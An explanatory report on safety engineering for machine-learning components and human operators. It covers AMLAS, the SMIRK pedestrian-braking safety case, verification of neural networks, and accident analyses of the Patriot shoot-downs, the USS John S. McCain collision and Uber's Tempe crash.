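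A larger test set with the same mix would only measure the 1.04% more precisely. In a test set of 10,000 swimmers, just 10 are face down at night. If the detector misses 4 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on such swimmers is 12% to 74%.

The wrong mix can also make engineers choose the wrong model. Suppose they have two improved versions.

| Model | Miss rate on the test set | Miss rate in real rescues |
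|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.04% | 2.95% |
| Misses half as many ordinary swimmers | 0.54% | 2.48% |
| Misses half as many face-down swimmers at night | 1.02% | 1.95% |

By the test score, the model that improves on ordinary swimmers is far better, but the other one would save more people.

The remedy is to report the miss rate for each group separately and then weight each rate by how often the group occurs in use. This requires knowing that frequency (here, 5%), which rescue records may understate because they can leave out people who were never found. The remedy also works only for groups that the engineers thought of, since weighting cannot reveal a group that is missing from both the training data and the test set.

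### AMLAS

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a method for building the safety case of a learned component while engineers develop it. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety case, the safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. Here is how the method might work for the swimmer detector.

The engineers first state the operating conditions, such as open water by day or night, waves up to 1.5 metres, and people in any posture and clothing. They also state the boat's requirements for the detector, which can be less strict if a radar independently detects people in the water.

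They then turn this need into measurable requirements. Under AMLAS, these always include performance requirements, such as detecting 99% of swimmers by 90 metres, and robustness requirements, such as meeting that figure in every posture and light. An average over all swimmers would satisfy the performance requirement and still hide the 40%.

Next come requirements for the data, of four kinds:

- Relevance: the frames come from a camera at the height of the boat's own.
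- Completeness: they cover all the conditions, including face-down people at night.
- Accuracy: the labels mark every swimmer, even those whom a labeller would find hard to see.
- Balance: no important group is too small to learn from or to test.

The engineers must justify why data meeting these requirements would be enough to train a safe model, and then check that the data they collected meet them. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs at 7 times of day, in 7 kinds of weather, with 8 degrees of obstruction. A systematic check of the 16,856 combinations would reveal, for instance, that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Most practical systems can't cover every combination, so the engineers must explain why each gap is acceptable.

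Next, the developers train several candidate models and compare them on internal test data. A separate team then tests the chosen model on verification data that the developers have never seen. The data stays secret because developers who knew that the model missed a swimmer in one frame could adjust it to detect that swimmer without fixing the general problem. The separate team looks for realistic conditions in which the model fails. It also checks robustness, for example by adding blur until the model fails and relating that amount of blur to spray on a real lens. Finally, the engineers install the model on the boat and test the whole system.

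AMLAS takes the acceptable number of missed swimmers from the safety analysis of the whole boat, so a mistake in that analysis carries over. The method also focuses on models trained in advance on labelled examples, though Hawkins and colleagues think parts of it, particularly those on safety requirements and data, could benefit reinforcement learning.

### SMIRK, a worked safety case from 2022

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case, based on AMLAS, for a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Object detectors have improved since then, so SMIRK's accuracy is mainly of historical interest, but few safety cases for learned components can be inspected in such detail.

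The operating conditions were deliberately easy, with a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detected an object less than 4 seconds from a collision, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters checked the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the novelty filter, rejected detections that did not resemble the training data (see "Runtime monitors and fallback behaviour").

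The simulator had eight human figures. Borg and colleagues used three for development, two for internal tests and three for verification, so every human figure in the final test was new to the model. Engineers from a company that had taken no part in developing the model ran that test on 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With novelty filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
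| Misses in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector alone did not meet the requirement on false detections. With the filter, it did, but the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. This trade-off may still make sense because, according to the hazard analysis, a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but has almost no chance to counteract needless emergency braking.

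The extra misses were very unevenly distributed. Misses at all distances rose from 54 to 2,600 for the only adult man in the verification data, a construction worker, but only from 74 to 87 for the woman. All three pedestrian figures used in development wore casual or business clothes, so the filter may have rejected work clothes as unfamiliar. The system still passed because the requirements apply to the average over all pedestrians. Missing construction workers would be particularly bad on a real road, since they spend more time in the roadway than most people.

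The detector also did worse on people at the edge of the picture. It found 84% of them, or 78% with the filter.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 but hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. Both times, the detector recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity, so a better model would not have prevented either collision.

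The safety case supports a claim only about simulated roads. The simulator contained only scripted objects, and those that SMIRK had to ignore were simple shapes such as cones and cubes, whereas real roads have dogs, mannequins and posters of people. The 93% requirement came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, although Borg and colleagues also checked that it worked for SMIRK.

### Cars that take instructions

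A vision-language-action (VLA) model needs further safety arguments, because a passenger can tell it to do something dangerous. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two reusable arguments. The first is meant to show that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as to reverse when a pedestrian is behind it, and the second that it accepts safe ones. The second is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but be useless.

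They divide each argument into situations such as turning at an intersection, overtaking and reversing. To find the dangerous instructions, they use an established car industry method for assessing how each function could fail, how severe the result would be, and whether anyone could control it. They add a list of safe events, which describe what should happen when the car follows a good instruction.

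Yu and colleagues apply the arguments to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in the CARLA simulator. The resulting partial safety case shows which claims need evidence, but that evidence is still missing. The safety case includes no measurements of how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions or accepts safe ones.

That evidence will be hard to collect, because people can phrase an instruction in many ways and its safety depends on the scene. For example, "Go a bit closer" is harmless when the rescue boat is 50 metres from a swimmer but dangerous when it is 5 metres away. The tests therefore have to combine different wordings with all the conditions that engineers should already cover under AMLAS.

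### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses learning assurance, which aims to establish confidence in the data, the training process and the model's performance on new inputs, whereas DO-178C traces code to requirements. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reports that a joint study by EASA and a Swiss start-up defined the learning assurance framework. EASA later published a concept paper, which *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes as the agency's first usable guidance for applications that assist a person.

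Manufacturers cannot tell from general aims such as "the data are representative" what evidence will satisfy the regulator. EASA therefore commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis looked for concrete ways to show compliance.

The aviation industry's standard for machine learning is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. Its main document, called both ED-324 and ARP6983, is meant to guide development and certification. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which came out that month, still lists it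 as under development.

ED-324 may leave most questions about learned policies open even once it is published. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

EASA's rulemaking is also unfinished. The agency released its first proposal for detailed guidance on trustworthy AI for public comment in November 2025. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently, although its research ended in 2024. A manufacturer with a learned component in a critical role would probably have to agree on the evidence with the regulator case by case.

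### What a proof about a neural network covers

Because a neural network is a formula, engineers can prove that it has a stated property for every input in a stated region, as they can for ordinary code. A program called a solver either finds an input that violates the property or proves that none exists.

Take a network with a single neuron that decides when the boat should brake. It uses the distance d to a swimmer, in metres, and the speed v, in metres per second:

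score = max(0, v − 0.1d) − 1

The boat brakes if the score is above zero. The property to prove is that it always brakes when someone is within 60 metres and the boat is moving at 8 metres per second or faster. Under those conditions, v − 0.1d is at least 8 − 6 = 2, so the score is at least 1. This proves the property for infinitely many combinations of distance and speed. If the engineers changed 60 metres to 80, the solver would find a counterexample, because at 80 metres and 8 metres per second the score is −1.

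This neuron has two cases, one where the maximum is zero and one where it isn't, and its formula is a straight line in each. A network with 300 such neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one. Solvers have to rule out large groups of cases at once, and this gets harder as networks grow.

ACAS Xu gives uncrewed aircraft steering advice to keep them from hitting other aircraft. Hawkins and colleagues report that researchers used solvers on a neural-network version of it to ensure that the regions in which it gives a particular alert contain no inconsistent alerts. The tool DeepSafe identified regions of inputs for which the network in an uncrewed aircraft's control system would always advise a weak left turn.

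These proofs are useful because the network's inputs are a few physical quantities, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and engineers can state their requirements in the same terms. But a proof that the network always advises a weak left turn doesn't show that a weak left turn avoids the collision. It also doesn't cover a sensor that reports the wrong distance, another aircraft that turns unexpectedly, or an onboard computer that rounds numbers differently than the mathematical model does.

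Camera images are much harder, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make a swimmer. Researchers usually prove a weaker property called local robustness, which means that the model's output for one frame stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, such as 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this gives a user little information about how well the model works in rain. A drop on the lens may change thousands of pixels by 0.5. If the model misses the swimmer in the original frame, the proof shows only that it will also miss the swimmer in every nearly identical frame.

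### Would enough data solve the problem?

Many engineers would respond to a deficient model by collecting more data, which is often the right response. A few thousand frames of dummies floating face down at night might greatly reduce the 40% miss rate. A fleet can also record rare events that nobody would think to stage. Very large models can even do some tasks they weren't specifically trained for.

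The kind of data matters more than the amount. If face-down swimmers at night make up 0.1% of swimmer recordings, engineers need a million recordings to get 1,000 such cases. Staging these cases with dummies takes only 1,000 recordings, but someone first has to know about the gap. No amount of recording will cover every combination of conditions.

Some deficiencies don't shrink as the data grow. Suppose labellers overlook 30% of the face-down swimmers in night-time frames. A model that reproduces their labels perfectly will also miss 30%, whether it learns from ten thousand frames or ten million. If the same people label the test set, the model will appear to miss nobody. More data also won't correct a reward that favours fast approaches.

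Other data are too dangerous to collect, such as Hawkins and colleagues' example of a young child running in front of a fast car. Simulation can fill part of this gap if somebody shows that the differences from reality don't matter for safety. AMLAS therefore says that good data make a safe model possible, but don't alone guarantee that the model meets its safety requirements.

Retraining on new data produces a different model, which may miss some swimmers whom the old one detected, so the engineers have to verify it again. If they chose the new data by looking at which verification frames the old model failed, those frames are no longer hidden from development, and the engineers need fresh ones for verification.

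## Deficient training of the people

An operator training deficiency is a lack of knowledge or skill that the design assumes. It can occur in anyone whose actions the design relies on, including people who don't operate the machine. On the hypothetical rescue boat, the technician who replaces the camera must know that the software needs a new calibration. The commander who sends the boat out must know that its detector works badly in low sun. The deckhand who hoists it aboard must know that the propeller can start by itself until someone removes the safety key.

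Nobody can train people before they fall into the sea, so a rescue boat that is safe only when the swimmer keeps still has a design error. Tiredness isn't a training deficiency either, although an observer can mistake it for one.

### Knowledge, practice and skill loss

Suppose the operator has to steer the boat with a joystick when its camera fails. An operator who doesn't recognise the alert lacks knowledge, which a short lesson can provide. An operator who recognises it but has never steered the boat in waves lacks a skill that comes from practice and can't be learned from a manual. An operator who steered well a year ago but has let the boat steer itself on every mission since may have lost the skill.

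A written exam would detect only the missing knowledge. An examiner has to watch the operator steer to detect the other two problems, and needs the operator's score from the end of the original course to tell those two apart.

Skill loss is a particular problem with automation because the machine normally does the task. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) says that pilots who rely heavily on automated flight control can lose basic proficiency. It also rejects the common belief that more automation reduces the need for training. Operators have to understand how the software reaches its decisions, or they can't tell when to overrule it.

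### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the software can mistake many more things for a missile. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for manual engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army came to trust the mode, and then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

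On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because of the aircraft's flight profile and its lack of reply to "friend or foe" signals. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have replied, had a fault that the crew didn't know about, and the Patriot battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second type of signal.

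The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through another battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. FlightGlobal describes them as newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks.

The inquiry found that the crew were "fully trained", but that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew therefore met the Army's standard but lacked the skill the design required, which was recognising a wrong classification. *Machine Failing* cites evidence that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft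 for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army left this out of operator training.

The US investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The battery's mode is less clear. The British summary says the crew launched the missile, while Hawley's account implies that batteries were using automatic mode at the time.

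After this accident, commanders put the launchers on standby so that the software couldn't fire without human review. On 2 April, a Patriot computer reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

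The director either didn't know what the order would do in that mode or forgot under pressure. Both are easy to practise for, but a launcher that required confirmation before firing would have been a better safeguard. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes an official summary in which two batteries reported an incoming missile. A trained crew should know that such agreement can be weak evidence, because overlapping radars can produce false tracks.

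### How often the alarm would be false

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 9 engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Because sorties far outnumbered missile engagements, crews needed training on false alarms. If the software mistook 1 sortie in 10,000 for a missile, there would be about 4 false alarms for 9 real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. At 1 in 1,000, there would be 41 false alarms, or 82% of all alarms. A crew told only that the software is right about aircraft 99.9% of the time would probably not guess that most alarms are false.

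Hawley counts 2 of the 11 engagements as hits on friendly aircraft. The other nine give good reason to trust the system, since the Board judged eight of them successes and the ninth a probable success, and Iraqi missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. Crews trained to doubt every alarm might have let a missile through. They needed a quick way to tell which alarms to doubt, and the Board recommended giving operators more control through combined changes to software, displays and training.

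### The USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore after the destroyer's crew lost track of which console was steering. The ship wasn't autonomous, but a person taking over from a robot can make the same mistake. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

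Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* describes what happened on the bridge. At 5:19 a.m., the captain noticed that the helmsman was having trouble steering and adjusting the engines at the same time, so he ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the engines at another console. During the transfer, the crew accidentally moved the steering there too and unlinked the two throttles. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, and the ship began to turn left. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, which made the ship turn faster. Nothing on the destroyer had broken when it collided with another ship five minutes after the captain's first order.

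PassageMaker, a boating publication, reprints the NTSB's 27 findings. The NTSB found that the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The steering was also in a backup mode that let one console take control without any action at the other. The NTSB also found that the written procedures didn't explain how to transfer control between consoles, and that the Navy hadn't ensured that the crew could perform basic functions such as this transfer. Pressing an emergency button would have restored steering and probably prevented the collision. Fatigue also contributed.

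The gaps in training extended well beyond the person at the console. The Naval Safety Command notes that the lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. Soule, who analysed the official reports, writes that sailors could qualify without demonstrating a transfer of control. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching the system had himself received less than an hour of instruction, according to a ProPublica investigation carried by gCaptain. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures.

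### From a list of tasks to a test

Assurance starts with a list of every task the design leaves to people, including what they must do when something fails. Each task needs a time limit and a way to show that the person can do it. For the rescue boat, part of the list might look like this.

| Person | Task | Time available | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Stop the boat at 4 m/s when the detector misses a swimmer | About 20 seconds | Unannounced misses in a simulator |
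| Technician | Calibrate a new camera | An hour | Finds a camera that the examiner has misaligned |
| Commander | Keep the boat in port when the sun is low | Several minutes | Decisions on a mixed set of forecasts |
| Helicopter crew | Lower the cable only after the boat has stopped | A few seconds | Joint exercise with the boat's operator |

At 12 metres per second, the operator would have about two seconds for the first task. No course will teach people to do it reliably in that time, so the trainers should return the task to the designers.

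Training has to cover what the machine does badly. Operators could watch recordings of swimmers the detector missed and guess the score before seeing it. Hawley recommends "tough cases" that stretch trainees, and thinks people should build trust gradually and separately for each kind of situation. An Army board of inquiry criticised pre-2003 Patriot training for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking. Hawley compares crews trained this way to brittle software, because they also fail when a situation doesn't match the script.

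Operators need simulators because real failures are too rare to learn from. If the boat makes two approaches per mission and 1 approach in 1,000 fails, an operator who does 100 missions a year will see one failure every five years. A simulator can present ten in a morning. But if every session contains ten failures, operators will expect them, so most sessions should contain none. The simulation must also include the other alarms that a real failure would set off, which Boeing's tests of MCAS did not. Hawley warns that extreme situations are the hardest to simulate, although people need the skill most in them.

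Some exercises have to involve the whole team. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports on a Navy investigation into how the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. The investigators blamed, among other things, a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the Navy's summary also mentions a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of its strike group. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, a problem that training each crew separately is unlikely to fix.

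### Measuring whether the training works

How often people accept the machine's good proposals and how often they reject its bad ones together show whether they rely on it when they should. Attendance records and exam passes don't show this. As a hypothetical example, three groups of operators judge approaches that the boat proposes.

| Training | Good approaches accepted | Bad approaches rejected |
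|---|---|---|
| Basic course | 100% | 20% |
| Basic course plus warnings to distrust the boat | 80% | 90% |
| Basic course plus practice on the boat's known weaknesses | 97% | 80% |

If 1 approach in 1,000 is bad, and accepting it does 1,000 times as much harm as needlessly rejecting a good one, the expected harm per 1,000 approaches is 800 units after the basic course, about 300 after the warnings and about 230 after the practice, where one unit is the harm from one needless rejection. Trainees given the warnings catch the most bad approaches but needlessly reject about 200 good ones. If accepting a bad approach did only 20 times as much harm, the basic course would lead to the least harm, because the other groups' needless rejections would outweigh the benefit of the few extra bad approaches they catch.

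Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. An operator who rejects all 10 bad approaches in a simulator could still miss up to 26% of such approaches (the 95% upper confidence limit).

To find out whether the practice caused an improvement, trainers can assign operators to the courses at random and test everyone on failures that neither course covered. They should test again months later, before any refresher, because a score from the day after a refresher is a poor guide to how people will perform just before the next one. If scores have dropped too far by then, refreshers should be more frequent.

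Accident investigations can't replace such an experiment, since nobody knows what a better trained crew would have done with the same Tornado on its screen. After 2003, the Army added Patriot exercises based on the shoot-downs and taught trainees how to query the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. He gives no before-and-after rates, so the training may have helped somewhat, but crews seem to have learned the particular cases better than the general skill. He adds that training times had hardly increased and that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient.

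### Retraining after an update

An update that improves the machine can make the team worse if operators keep their old habits. Suppose the old detector misses 10 of 100 swimmers in foam and 1 of 100 in low sun. Operators have learned to watch the video closely in foam, where they catch 80% of the detector's misses, but they catch only 10% in low sun. The team misses 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 swimmers out of 200. A new model misses 1 swimmer in foam and 6 in low sun, so the detector's misses fall from 11 to 7. If the operators keep watching closely only in foam, the team misses 0.2 + 5.4 = 5.6 swimmers, almost twice as many as before. If they learn to watch closely in low sun instead, and the two catch rates swap, the team misses 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1.

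Engineers can find such changes by comparing the two models frame by frame, as they do when checking a deployed model. Trainers then check whether any difference affects a task on their list. Operators need no training for a change they would never notice, but if a change affects when they have to step in, they need a briefing, simulator practice and a new test before the update goes live.

The Naval Safety Command draws a similar lesson from the McCain. A sailor qualified on one version of a system may be unable to operate another safely, so the Command asks whether upgrades come with new training. A fleet whose boats are updated over several weeks has the same problem, because operators who switch boats also switch versions. Updating all boats at once would avoid this, but any new flaw would then reach every boat on the same day.

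### "Train the operator" as an excuse

Blaming the operator is often cheaper than redesigning the machine. After the McCain collision, the Navy charged the captain with homicide and the chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. ProPublica found that the Navy pursued both men while its own investigators were learning how much the navigation system's design had contributed. The captain pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018, according to Professional Mariner. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Machine Failing* reports that an Army project, set up after the shoot-downs to study how alert Patriot operators were, ended up warning against blaming them too much.

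Hawley goes further and says that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, some training requirements are really design errors, because they assume a skill that hardly anyone can acquire. Even well-trained people have limits (see "What a human supervisor can and cannot catch").

But the McCain collision also shows why training matters. Moving control from one console to another and pressing the emergency button are basic tasks that most sailors could learn in an afternoon. Redesign is also slow. The Navy announced only in August 2019, two years after the collision, that it would replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones. Ships had to sail in the meantime, and better training was one of the few ways to make them safer right away.

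Training is a legitimate remedy if ordinary crew members can do the task in the time available, with the information they will have, and can still do it months later. The organisation must also be able to keep the training going and keep people in the job long enough. The McCain's transfer of control meets these conditions, but stopping a boat within two seconds doesn't, however good the course. The Tornado case lies in between because the crew had a minute and could have learned more about false alarms, but they lacked the wider air picture, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

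## Deciding which kind of error caused an accident

After an accident, the manufacturer, the crew and the investigators may each name a different cause. Four questions make their claims easier to check:

1. Would harm have followed if everything had worked exactly as specified? If so, there was a design error.
2. Did the shipped system compute something other than what its design or trained model called for? If so, it had an implementation bug.
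3. Was the learned function wrong on an input that its engineers meant it to handle? If so, the model had a training deficiency.
4. Did a person lack something the design assumed? If it was knowledge or skill, there was an operator training deficiency.

The answer to more than one of these questions can be yes. They follow from the definitions of the four sources of error and are not an official method of investigation.

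When investigators ask whether an accident would still have happened if everything had worked as specified, they should assume that the machine met its specification and that people acted as ordinary trained people do in that job. A specification can say that the operator of a rescue boat will spot every swimmer the detector misses and stop the boat within two seconds. If investigators assumed that the operator would do this, they could never attribute a collision with a missed swimmer to a design error, because the operator would always be at fault.

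It also helps to ask whether the accident would have gone differently without each error, since investigators may find bugs that played no part in it.

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline of what the software did, which investigators reconstructed from data that Uber supplied.

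| Time before impact | Speed | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
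| 2.5 s | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains the odd predictions. The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. During the several seconds Herzberg was walking across the road, the software repeatedly predicted her path as if she had just appeared.

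The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking unusually fast. The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

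The delay itself had a limited effect. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and needed 27 metres to stop if it braked at 7 metres per second squared. By a rough calculation, braking that hard immediately would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, so even without the delay the car would have hit her at about 35 mph.

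The Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better. Uber's system switched it off automatically, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Sometimes slowing the car was enough, because it gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British research organisation got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

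The collision involved a design error, because the software did what Uber had designed it to do and a person died. The software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, discarded useful position data, and ruled out braking hard to reduce the impact of an unavoidable collision. Uber could have foreseen the situation. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers, and the operators' training course allowed for jaywalkers by using motorised dummies as pedestrians.

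Nothing in the two reports points to an implementation bug. The system recorded no sensor or system failures, and the NTSB says the lack of emergency braking was by design. A silent bug wouldn't show up in such records, so the reports don't rule one out.

The model probably also had a training deficiency. "Pedestrian" was one of its classes and Uber allowed testing at night, but the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB doesn't describe the training data, so it isn't clear whether, for example, it included too few people pushing bicycles. When Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software, the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking in time. Uber had also changed the path prediction and the braking rules, so this doesn't show whether better recognition alone would have been enough.

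The operator was trained but inattentive. She had finished a three-week course and completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber banned phones, but hers streamed a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor, so this accident differs from the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, in which the crew lacked a skill.

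According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, so the task was probably feasible for somebody who was watching. But people may not keep watching a car that rarely needs intervention (see "What a human supervisor can and cannot catch"), and Uber had made it less likely that they would. In autumn 2017, it reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. It knew that operators broke the phone ban, because it had caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. It had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) adds that Uber acknowledged underestimating how hard the cars would be for drivers to handle.

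These are also design errors if the design includes the test programme as well as the car. The programme relied on one person to stay alert, and nobody checked that she did.

### The V-BAT injuries

Tempe is unusually well documented, but little is public about an injury involving the V-BAT, a military drone that takes off and lands vertically, made by the US company Shield AI. Reuters reports that on 12 May 2026, a V-BAT propeller severed two of a Romanian navy official's fingers and fractured a third during a Shield AI training exercise on a boat off Texas. Shield AI blamed "a violation of established safety procedures", not a product defect, but didn't disclose which procedure. Romania's defence ministry was still investigating and said it was too early to draw conclusions about fault.

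Even if Shield AI is right, the design may have been at fault. People break a procedure because nobody taught it to them, because they are in a hurry, or because following it makes the job awkward. During an earlier test, a V-BAT had partially severed a US Navy official's fingers. Shield AI responded with new landing gear and put warning stickers near the propeller, but a sticker only works if people read and obey it. If ordinary crews tend to reach too close to a turning propeller, the design needs a guard, or a lock that keeps the engine off while anyone is within reach. Leaving out such protection would then be a design error, even if every injured person broke a rule. Two injuries are too few to establish that crews tend to do this, and Reuters doesn't report how either hand reached the propeller.

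A bug might also have started the engine without a command, or kept it running after a command to stop. The drone's records should show whether either happened. Nothing in the report suggests that a learned function was involved.

Training is harder to judge. If the Romanian official was there to learn, the instructors needed to plan for beginners' mistakes. Investigators would need the written procedure, the training records and the drone's data to decide whether training was at fault. Without the specification, outsiders often can't tell a design error from a bug, as in the YFQ-42A crash.

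Reuters also reports that crashes destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet within 18 months, according to two people with knowledge of the matter. Shield AI didn't comment on this figure, but said its customers have had only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025. Both figures can be true, because they cover different fleets. Shield AI also says V-BATs have flown 18,000 hours since 2019. If this total includes its own fleet, that fleet's loss rate was at least one drone per 360 flight hours, and probably higher, since it can't have flown all those hours in 18 months.

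Such a crash rate would be a good reason to examine the flight software, but it is weak evidence about the injuries, because a drone that flies perfectly can still hurt the person who handles it on deck. To calculate an injury rate, we would need to know how many times people worked near the propeller, which Reuters doesn't report.

A former product manager, Jacob Miller, alleges that Shield AI falsified or removed data in its internal accident reports. Shield AI says his claims lack merit. If he is right, investigators can't rely on the company's records to answer any of the four questions and would need evidence from elsewhere.

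### Four invented cases

In borderline cases, the answer often depends on what somebody wrote down before the accident. These examples use the invented rescue boat.

Suppose an autonomous boat hits a man lying on a paddleboard because its detector labeled him "debris". Its engineers had given the detector only three labels, "swimmer", "boat" and "debris", and none was correct for him. If the designers specified exactly these labels, the detector learned what they specified, and the list is a design error. If they specified that the boat must detect every person on or in the water, and the engineers who prepared the data forgot people on boards, the error is a training deficiency. In both cases, adding more images of paddleboarders won't help until someone changes the labels.

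A boat approaches swimmers too fast because its reward gives more points for saving time than it deducts for speed. This is a training deficiency if the specification requires slow approaches and a design error if it doesn't. Both errors are present if the specification limits the boat to 3 metres per second near people but also prescribes this reward formula. The specification then contradicts itself, and engineers who follow the formula exactly will train a policy that breaks the limit. The designers have to correct the formula before the engineers retrain the policy.

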